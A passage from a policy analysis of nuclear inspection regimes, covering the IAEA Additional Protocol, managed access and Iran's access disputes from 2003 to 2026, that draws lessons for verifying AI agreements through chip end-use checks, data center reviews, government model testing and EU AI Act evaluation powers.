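Article 6 lists what inspectors may do at each type of location. On a nuclear site, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and attach seals. Where a state has declared nuclear material elsewhere, they may also count and measure it and read the relevant records. At an equipment maker, they may examine production and shipping records that bear on safeguards.

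The list is shortest for places that the agency names itself, which can be anywhere. Inspectors must begin there with environmental samples, such as wipes, soil or water. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open, and they need the state's agreement for anything more. Sampling is useful because a laboratory can analyze individual particles from a wipe, a technique that had proved powerful in Iraq. It would be much less useful at a workshop that had built centrifuges but never put uranium in them.

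Governments also disagreed over who should approve future inspection techniques. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain wanted each state to approve any new method used on its territory. Germany proposed approval by the Board, so that the rules would be the same everywhere. The committee accepted this for all declared places, with a duty to consult the state first. In practice, approval means that the Board has reviewed the method without objection. A single government therefore cannot veto a new method at its declared sites.

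Article 9 provides for sampling over wide areas, which could in principle find a secret plant at an unknown location. It was the most ambitious of the secretariat's ideas, and the committee added further conditions to it. The agency cannot use the technique until the Board has approved both it and the procedures, and must then consult the state. China said nobody had shown that the technique worked, and European governments doubted its value where borders are close and rivers run through several countries.

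### What the state may hide

A state can ask for managed access on three grounds: to prevent the spread of information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The first ground matters to countries with centrifuge technology. Germany pointed out that a late-1950s secrecy agreement on centrifuges had been one of the most effective barriers to the spread of nuclear weapons. It even wanted to make managed access compulsory.

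The committee rejected vaguer grounds suggested by Australia (national security), Germany (classified information) and Mexico (confidential information). The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything as classified. The United States said its experience of inspections with the former Soviet Union showed that managed access could protect secrets and still give the other side the assurance it needed.

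Article 7 says that the arrangements, whatever they let a state hide, "shall not preclude" the work needed for "credible assurance" that nothing is undeclared at that place. Greece wanted to add that the agency decides which activities are necessary. The chairman replied that the words were superfluous because everyone already understood this. They would have been worth including, because a state that wants to obstruct a visit can quote the text, while the agency has to cite the minutes of a 1997 meeting. Even so, the agency is in a stronger position than a chemical weapons inspection team, which has no such understanding to cite when the host covers something up.

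### When a state offers something else

If a state is "unable" to provide access to a place without nuclear material, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way, without delay. If the agency named the place itself, this can include samples from adjacent ground. Article 8 also lets a state offer more access than the protocol requires.

The phrase "every reasonable effort" came from a dispute over private property. In 1995 Brazil warned that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might have to admit inspectors. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to request access to manufacturers' premises. Its early drafts included a constitutional exception worded almost identically to the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

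Germany tried to extend the constitutional exception to every location, including nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and many others opposed this. Australia argued that states could not accept a treaty and then use their domestic circumstances to avoid its duties. Spain answered that its constitution protected private premises. The committee removed all references to constitutions from the articles on access and settled on the phrase "every reasonable effort", which Germany had proposed for places without nuclear material.

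Mexico thought this kind of wording might create loopholes, while the chairman and Britain insisted that it was a serious obligation. Both had a point. A government is excused from providing access only if it is unable to, not if it is merely unwilling. But a government can often make itself unable, for example by never passing a law that lets officials enter private laboratories.

The protocol adds no penalty for refusing access outright. The older agreement still applies, so the Board can demand action and report the state to the Security Council, and the agency can still request a special inspection. A government determined to keep inspectors out could do what North Korea did.

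### Which states have accepted it

States conclude an Additional Protocol voluntarily, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) notes. If a state with an ordinary safeguards agreement concludes one, it must accept every article.

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*, 143 states had a protocol in force at the end of October 2024, up from about 90 in March 2009. Another 12 had signed one but not brought it into force, including Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia and Iran. Eight states with significant nuclear activities had not begun to negotiate one: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela.

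Some governments consider ordinary safeguards sufficient and the protocol an unnecessary burden. Egypt refuses to take on further duties until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepts a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region, an objection that no change to the protocol's text would meet.

The concessions made in 1996 and 1997 seem to have persuaded some states to accept the Additional Protocol but not others. Germany, Japan, Belgium and Spain negotiated hard over notice, private property and trade secrets, and all four have a protocol in force. Egypt, Syria, Brazil and Argentina also obtained some of what they asked for, but none of them has one in force. Better protection for companies could win over governments with commercial concerns, but it did little for those whose complaint was that other states, above all the nuclear powers and Israel, did not carry the same burden.

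### The nuclear powers' versions

States raised that complaint throughout the negotiation. When the Board discussed the secretariat's draft in June 1996, 28 of the 32 states that spoke asked whether the new rules would apply to everyone. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states were free to refuse all of the rules, but they agreed to announce which ones they would accept before the Board voted. Each then chose its own measures.

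| State | In force | Physical access for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2009 | Yes, except where national security is directly involved |
| Britain | 2004, revised 2020 | Yes, where the activity has a link to a state without nuclear weapons |
| France | 2004 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Russia | 2007 | None |
| China | 2002 | None |
| India | 2014 | None |

Russia and China report mainly on nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reports on nuclear exports.

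The American offer was the broadest. In a letter to the Board in May 1997, Clinton promised to accept the whole protocol except for "information or locations of direct national security significance". The resulting agreement covers civilian activities, and the United States decides when and where to use managed access. Because the exclusion is part of the agreement, the United States can keep inspectors out of a sensitive building without violating its commitments, whereas blocking a challenge inspection would violate them.

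American law adds a procedure for the owner of the building. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, section 8122 of title 22, the government must give the owner, operator or occupant a written notice as soon as possible after it hears from the IAEA. The notice has to state:

- the purpose of the visit and why the agency chose this location;
- what the inspectors will do there;
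- when the visit will begin and how long it should last;
- the inspectors' names and titles.

If officials cannot reach anyone, they may post the notice at the site, so an owner cannot stop the visit by being away. Each visit needs a new notice, and the inspectors must show their credentials before they enter. A warrant can narrow what they may do. The visit may not extend to prices, personnel files, patents or research data, among other things, unless the protocol requires it. The ban also covers financial and sales records, except for production and shipment data, which inspectors need to follow equipment.

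The American exemptions do little harm to the search for secret weapons programs, since everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center says the American protocol is meant to help the IAEA develop better tools for use in other countries. The exemptions were tolerable because the protocol still showed that the nuclear powers would share some of the burden. In an agreement on AI training, the United States and China would be the main states to inspect, so similar exemptions would remove much of the point of inspections.

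### Why inspectors use it

The IAEA requests complementary access in its own name, so no government has to accuse another in public. A state that requests a challenge inspection has to do so in its own name. Under complementary access, a state with a suspicion can pass its evidence to the agency, as the United States did with its satellite images of North Korea, and the secretariat then decides whether the evidence raises a question.

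A visit also need not imply wrongdoing. At a nuclear site, the agency can ask to see a building just to confirm that nothing undeclared is there. Finding nothing is the normal result and doesn't cause the embarrassment of a fruitless challenge inspection.

The declarations let inspectors ask routine questions, such as whether a building matches its description on the site map or whether an exporter's report matches what the buyer has declared. Most of these questions have unremarkable answers. Because the agency asks them of many countries, a single request gives little reason to suspect the country that receives it. The visits also take little extra effort, since the secretariat planned to combine most visits to nuclear sites with inspections already taking place.

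These advantages are greatest at places the state has declared, however. The OPCW also inspects declared sites routinely, without comparable trouble. A challenge inspection is more fairly compared with a visit to a place the IAEA has chosen itself, outside anything the state has reported. There the agency needs a question or an inconsistency, has to begin with samples, and may have to accept a substitute. Such a request looks much more like an accusation, and the secretariat was already promising restraint toward equipment makers before the talks began. Rosenthal and colleagues worry that such assurances set the bar for access too high and could bring back the lax practice of the years before 1991. Regular use of complementary access is good evidence that states will tolerate frequent, short-notice visits to places they have declared, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate frequent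 searches elsewhere.

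## Iran: negotiated access from 2003 to 2026

Iran has twice applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, from December 2003 to February 2006 and from January 2016 to February 2021. It did so first to keep its case away from the Security Council and then to get relief from sanctions, and it stopped each time the bargain failed. In 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants, it also stopped allowing many of the ordinary inspections that its 1974 safeguards agreement requires.

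### Voluntary access, 2003–2006

In August 2002 press reports exposed two secret nuclear projects in Iran, an underground enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for bombs. In September the IAEA asked to visit both sites.

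*IAEA Safeguards* (Goldschmidt 2008) lists the delays that followed. Goldschmidt headed the agency's safeguards department at the time. The visit planned for October did not take place until the end of February 2003. Inspectors then asked to see a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company. Officials first declined, then opened part of the site but said they had no keys to one building. Inspectors got full access in May but could not take samples until August, after Iran had made considerable changes to the premises. At Lashkar Ab'ad, Iran had dismantled a pilot plant for laser enrichment three months before inspectors arrived.

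The samples from Kalaye nevertheless contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. To avoid referral to the Security Council, it agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and sign the protocol. Iran signed on 18 December and began applying the protocol provisionally, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

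Inspectors now had a right to complementary access, but it did not cover everything they needed. At the Parchin military site they asked for a "visit" outside the protocol so that they could look around from the start. Iran let them choose one of four areas and asked them to keep the number of buildings low, so they picked five buildings. Iran also restricted their use of cameras and kept them from interviewing some officials who had bought equipment. By September 2005 the agency was asking Iran for openness "beyond the formal requirements" of its safeguards agreement and the protocol.

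On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. The agency could object but could not enforce the protocol, because Iran had not ratified it. Iran then used more of its rights under the ordinary agreement. Goldschmidt notes that in January 2007 it objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted and turned down 10 replacements.

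### The 24-day procedure of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and agreed to apply the protocol again and let the IAEA monitor its centrifuge workshops. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which reaffirms that Iran "shall cooperate fully as the IAEA requests" to resolve outstanding issues (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

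Iran's obstruction at undeclared sites had gone on for months at a time, so Annex I of the deal set deadlines for disputes over them:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| No fixed time | The IAEA explains its concern and asks Iran for clarification |
| 0 | If the answer is unsatisfactory, the IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons |
| 0–14 | Iran grants access or agrees with the IAEA on another way to resolve the concern |
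| 14–21 | If they cannot agree, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight parties can advise, by five votes, what Iran must do |
| 21–24 | Iran does it |

The five-vote threshold was the Western negotiators' main achievement, because it let the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union decide the matter even if Iran, Russia and China all voted against them.

If Iran still refused, a complaint could go through up to 35 days of further talks, unless the parties extended them. The complaining government could then notify the Security Council, and the UN sanctions lifted under the deal would return after another 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them off, so in this case the veto favored the complaining government. The process from request to renewed sanctions would take about 89 days.

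Critics objected that 24 days was much too long and that the Obama administration had promised something better. In April 2015, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had said he expected "anywhere, anytime" access. After the deal, Secretary of State John Kerry said that no such standard existed in arms control and that negotiators had never discussed it. Kerry may have described the negotiations accurately, but Moniz had encouraged people to expect more.

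Supporters had two good replies. First, the deal added a deadline where there had been none. The protocol's 24 hours is the minimum notice inspectors must give, and, as Goldschmidt had complained, the protocol sets no time limit for the state to provide the access requested. Second, Moniz argued that nuclear material leaves traces that nobody can reliably remove in 24 days. The Kalaye case supported his argument, since traces remained there even though Iran had had months to renovate the site.

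Less reassuringly, Iran had razed a site called Lavisan-Shian by early 2004, and inspectors who took samples there that June found no sign of nuclear material. Olli Heinonen, who had succeeded Goldschmidt at the IAEA, accepted that Iran could not erase a large plant in 24 days but thought it could hide smaller work. Designing the explosives for a bomb, for example, need not involve uranium. The deadline was probably short enough for inspectors to detect an enrichment plant but too long for them to detect a small workshop or a set of documents. The 24 days also started only after the exchange of explanations, for which the deal set no time limit.

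An anytime-anywhere rule would have required Iran to admit inspectors much faster, but Iran would be very unlikely to have signed an agreement containing one. Even a challenge inspection gives the host about five days before it must admit inspectors.

### Two undeclared sites, 2020

The first serious test came under the protocol rather than the deal's special procedure. In January 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse, and Israel shared material from it with the IAEA. In summer 2019 the agency asked Iran about three undeclared places. Most of the suspected work there dated from 2003 or earlier.

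On 26 and 27 January 2020 the agency requested complementary access to two of the locations. It suspected that Iran had converted uranium ore near Varamin and stored or used nuclear material near Marivan, where Iran may also have tested explosives outdoors. Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. Satellite images showed what looked like cleaning at Marivan starting in July 2019, when the agency began sending its questions.

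Iran refused on 28 January. It said it had no duty to answer allegations about past activities, which it considered closed since the Board ended an earlier inquiry in December 2015. It also rejected requests based on material from a hostile intelligence service. The first objection has some appeal, since the Board had accepted the closure as one of the concessions made for the deal. But the agency was asking where uranium had gone, and a safeguards agreement covers old uranium as well as new. The second objection had little legal weight because the protocol lets the agency use any information it has.

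In June 2020 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had denied access to two sites for more than four months. On 19 June the Board voted 25 to 2, with seven abstentions, to call on Iran to provide access promptly. Russia and China voted against. The resolution included no penalty. On 26 August, during a visit by Grossi to Tehran, Iran agreed to open both sites "voluntarily". In return, the agency stated that, based on the information it then had, it had no further requests to visit undeclared places. Inspectors took samples at one site by early September and at the other at the end of the month, about seven and eight months after the agency requested access.

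Iran's timing probably had more to do with the UN Security Council than with the Board. On 20 August the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, tried to restore UN sanctions, and most of the Council rejected the attempt. Iran needed the Europeans to keep resisting Washington, and a dispute with inspectors would have made it harder for them to do so.

The 24-day procedure might have been faster, but the American withdrawal had weakened it. Without the United States, the Western parties had four votes on the Joint Commission, one short of the five they needed.

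The samples from both sites contained uranium particles produced by human activity, even though about 17 years had passed since the suspected work and Iran had demolished one site and apparently cleaned part of the other. Moniz was right about how long traces last, but the particles could not show where the rest of the material was or who had handled it. In 2023 the agency accepted that an old mine might explain the uranium at Marivan, though it still believed that Iran had tested explosives there. Its assessment of May 2025 placed both sites in a structured secret nuclear program that had run until the early 2000s. Inspectors could investigate such an old program because uranium, unlike deleted computer records, lasts for decades.

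### Protocol access ends in February 2021

After the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in stages. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist at the center of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Within days, parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop the extra inspections unless sanctions were lifted. The government did so on 23 February 2021, ending complementary access everywhere in Iran.

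The IAEA reports that since that date Iran has provided no updated declarations under the protocol and no complementary access. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the agency cannot say how many Iran has. For a while Iran left the agency's cameras running and kept the recordings itself, but it removed many of the cameras in June 2022 after another critical Board resolution. Iran also stopped following the requirement to supply design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The agency regards this requirement as a legal duty that Iran cannot drop on its own.

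Ordinary inspections of declared plants continued and produced good information. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, and its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. The agency could see Iran enriching uranium toward weapons grade at the plants it knew about, but without the protocol it could give no credible assurance that Iran had no other plants.

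### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety.

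Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Grossi replied that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities, including those that had been hit. In late September UN sanctions came back into force, after Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal's mechanism for restoring them. Grossi told the Board that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on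 Iran*. On 20 November the Board passed a new resolution, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

In early 2026 the agency became most worried about Isfahan. It had seen vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex there that held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. In June 2025 Iran had also announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. The agency asked to see both places on 6 February. Iran refused, saying both had been attacked and that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency then offered to examine the new plant's design information at an office in Tehran instead. Ten days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel began a new war against Iran.

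### Rival readings of the June 2026 memorandum

The fighting again stopped all inspections. Inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power plant, on 1–3 June. A week later, the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran provide complete information on its nuclear material and all the access needed to verify it. Diplomacy then briefly superseded this demand.

On 17 June President Trump, President Masoud Pezeshkian and Pakistan's prime minister signed a memorandum to end the war, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Under paragraph 8, printed in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the two countries would later agree on a mechanism for dealing with the enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran would dilute the material on site "under the supervision of the IAEA".

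Within a week, Trump, Iran and Grossi had given three incompatible accounts of this clause. Trump announced that Iran had accepted "highest level" inspections forever. *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms* (Sim, 2026) reported that Ali Bahreini, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said Iran had not yet agreed to any deployment of inspectors and that a working group still had to discuss it. Grossi argued that supervision was impossible without inspection, so visits were certain and only the date was open. An Iranian official answered that any visit to the enrichment sites would follow a final deal, according to the Associated Press' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026).

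Iran had the better reading on timing, because the clause tied supervision to dilution, which had to wait for an agreed mechanism. Grossi was right that the work would eventually require inspectors, and Trump's version had no visible basis in the clause. But Iran's safeguards agreement already required access, so the argument was in one sense beside the point. By treating access as still to be negotiated, the memorandum gave Iran a reason to withhold it in the meantime. Andrea Stricker, a think tank analyst, made a related objection to Fortune (2026). The memorandum promised that the United States would have the Board's resolutions on Iran terminated in a final deal, and she took this to mean closing the case on the unanswered questions.

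The two sides reached no final deal. The memorandum broke down in early July over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Argus Media, and its 60-day negotiating period ended on 17 August. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* reports that the two sides had paid little attention to nuclear issues during that time.

### Referral and the November board meeting

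On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against. The agency's statute requires it to report a finding of non-compliance, and the Western sponsors said in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the Board had delayed the report for more than a year to give Iran a chance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi again asked Iran for access.

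Inspectors went back to Bushehr on 12–15 September but had seen no other site by the time Grossi circulated his next report on 13 November. He still did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but inspectors had not checked Iran's for 17 months.

Iran gave two reasons for keeping inspectors out. First, it told the agency in a letter that talks on monitoring could not resume during "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president to attack again, especially against nuclear facilities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes the letter from a confidential report. The second reason was confidentiality. The United States was offering up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program,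 and as a Board member it would learn what inspectors found. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes an Iranian statement that there was no solid guarantee such information "would not be used for further attacks".

Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. He proposed "incremental steps" for the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, but maintained that access was urgent. In September, the four Western powers said that safeguards obligations "are not negotiable". At the board meeting on 19 November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's statements that no technical reason kept inspectors from the damaged sites.

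These replies address safety but hardly touch confidentiality. Iran's conduct at Bushehr suggests danger to inspectors is not the main obstacle. Iran reported four attacks on that site in March and April 2026, including one that damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor, yet it admitted inspectors in June. Inspectors can learn little of use to an attacker at Bushehr, since its location is well known and it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. At Isfahan, they could establish where the 60 percent uranium is, which two governments that have already bombed Iran want to know. Iran's fear is reasonable, though it also has a less respectable motive for withholding the location. Iraq made the same argument about its palaces in 1997.

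### What the attacks changed

Iran's foreign ministry says that the country's alleged non-compliance results from the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came a day before the first strike and concerned years of poor cooperation over undeclared sites. They also cannot explain the loss of complementary access, which had ended more than four years earlier. But the claim is largely true of the declared enrichment plants, where inspectors worked until the attacks began.

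Defenders of the strikes can point out that inspectors could only measure Iran's growing stockpile, while the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. However, the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* says most of the highly enriched uranium is likely intact but buried in underground stores, and Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* attributes a similar belief to the agency and Western governments. That uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The strikes may well have delayed a bomb, but the agency now has only an estimate of a stockpile it had previously measured in known places. How far the delay justified this loss of knowledge depends mainly on whether Iran has an undiscovered working enrichment plant, which the agency cannot rule out.

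The sequence of events could also affect how other governments treat inspectors. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, describes the Board's finding as the apparent start of an escalation that ended in air strikes, after which Iran accused Grossi of bias. A government under suspicion might conclude, as Iran plainly has, that cooperating with an inquiry helps its enemies choose targets. It might equally conclude that Iran would have been safer if it had answered the questions in 2019.

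Stronger legal powers might have helped earlier. In 2008 Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council commit in advance to a response in every case of non-compliance. The state would have to give inspectors access to places, people and documents within 24 hours, including at military sites. If it did not, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and then cut off its military supplies. Goldschmidt thought this rule would have brought Iran before the Council in 2003, when it did not yet have a working centrifuge plant at Natanz, instead of in 2006.

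The Council never adopted his plan, but the 2015 deal included a similar provision for the automatic return of sanctions. The sanctions returned as designed in 2025, despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but this did not bring inspectors back to the enrichment plants. By then the threat had lost much of its force, because Iran had already been under American sanctions for seven years and had just been bombed.

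## Inspections that chip buyers, data centers and AI companies already accept

Iran granted extra access when it expected sanctions relief, and withdrew it when the relief ended. Chip buyers and AI companies already make similar exchanges without a treaty. American officials visit foreign buyers of American chips, government institutes test models before release, and the European Union can demand access to models offered on its market. These arrangements rarely let an outsider into a data center, and none was designed to check a limit on training, but they show what governments and companies will tolerate and what they want in return.

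### Visits to buyers of American chips

The US government uses end-use checks to confirm that controlled goods, such as AI chips, are where the buyer said they would be. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes checks before an export license is granted and after the goods ship. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries them out, partly through officers posted at American embassies.

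American law cannot give these officers a right to enter a building in another country, so they depend on consent. In China they need the government's consent as well as the company's. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends officials along, so it can delay a visit without formally refusing it.

In October 2022 BIS set deadlines to discourage foreign governments from delaying checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use license exceptions for that company, and to ship it goods that need no license, they must get its written promise to cooperate with checks. If the obstruction continues for another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which requires exporters to get licenses that BIS often denies.

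The policy thus penalizes a company for its government's obstruction, which is unfair if the company would have allowed the visit. But it gives Chinese firms a reason to press their own ministry to allow one. BIS put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. By mid-December it had completed enough checks to remove about two dozen Chinese names, and it removed 27 more in August 2023, days before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing. The timing of the later removals suggests that diplomacy helped too.

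The same policy failed in Russia. In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow kept preventing checks. The United States had already cut off much of its trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Moscow had little left to lose by refusing.

An officer conducting a check can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the sales records, but does not learn what the chips have been computing or who has rented them from abroad. The deadlines are also long. A company faces its first penalty only after 60 days, which is enough time to move servers or borrow some for the visit. In a challenge inspection, by contrast, inspectors must get inside an undeclared factory in under a week.

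BIS carried out more than a thousand checks a year worldwide in the early 2020s, on goods of every kind. That is few for a trade involving millions of AI chips, and in 2023 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Washington can avoid the need for consent by checking chips before they leave the United States. When it agreed in January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, it required an independent US laboratory to test the chips before shipment. Such tests can confirm what is being sold, but not where it ends up. Chips that report their own location would help track them after export, but Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in its chips, after American lawmakers proposed a tracking requirement. A buyer may find an escorted inspector easier to accept than a permanent monitor inside the hardware.

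### Data centers that want chips without a license each time

BIS makes licensing easier for buyers that accept more access. In the fall of 2024 it opened its validated end-user program, which preapproves trusted foreign buyers, to data centers. An approved data center can receive AI chips without a separate license for each shipment. To qualify, it must describe its customers and security and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS can withdraw the approval if the data center later refuses a review.

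This is the clearest case of data center operators being asked to accept foreign officials on site as a normal condition of business. Officials can visit without accusing the operator of anything, and the same feature helped make complementary access routine at declared nuclear sites. But data centers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo cannot apply.

An earlier version of the program did cover companies in China, but in 2008 the GAO found that the Commerce Department had no agreement with the Chinese government allowing the on-site reviews promised under the program. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because a company can waive its own right to refuse inspections, but its government still controls who enters the country.

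In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI diffusion rule, which would have expanded the data center program and capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration has since relied more on individual deals.

The largest of these deals are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced that the Emirati company G42 would build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate its data centers. That November the department approved exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that the companies met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not mention a right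 of entry for American officials in its announcement.

Such a right may matter less where an American company runs the building, because its staff are inside every day, can see far more than a visiting inspector, and are subject to American law. Microsoft made a related arrangement when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. G42 gave security assurances, worked out in consultation with both governments, and Microsoft's president said his company could seek damages through arbitration if G42 broke them.

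The Gulf states accepted these conditions because they wanted chips they could not get in similar numbers elsewhere. They were also buying from an ally. China and the United States would be unlikely to let each other's companies operate their most advanced data centers.

### Government testing before release

Government testers have more direct access to the models than export officers do. The US testing center is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this fall. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

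The companies often give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This access is sensitive, but the testers examine a finished or nearly finished model, and its answers do not show how much computation went into training it or whether the company has another model in a different building.

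In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked companies to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The framework is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

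It is harder to judge how voluntary the testing framework is in practice. The White House finalized it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that refuses faces no published penalty, but it may fear the reaction of an administration that controls its export licenses and government contracts.

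Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, with the companies' consent. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

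The administration reversed itself within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported on October 12 that developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House.

The White House had some reason for its request, since a model that is good at finding software flaws could expose American systems before anyone had fixed the flaws. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and the companies were willing to share. If Washington hesitated even then, it would be far more reluctant to let Chinese testers examine an unreleased American model. The episode also shows that a company's consent achieves little when its government objects, as the GAO had found with on-site reviews in China.

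There are also doubts about the independence of the American center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Domestic testing can continue under such an arrangement, but a foreign government would have less reason to trust the results as evidence that an American company was keeping to an agreement.

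### The European Commission's legal power

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, and companies cannot lawfully refuse. The Act's duties on companies that provide these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

The Commission normally has to start with documents. It can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can require access through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, which can include access to the source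 code. Its request must give reasons and set a deadline.

A company that does not provide access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order it to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company can look up the maximum fine in advance, whereas Iraq and Iran could dispute what the consequences of a refusal would be. But the power is only four months old, so it is too early to say how the Commission will use it or whether it would impose a large fine on an American company over Washington's objections.

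Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers models but does not give officials a right to enter the data centers where they were trained. It also would not cover a secret government project, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that does not want to sell in Europe could largely avoid the Act by keeping its model off the European market.

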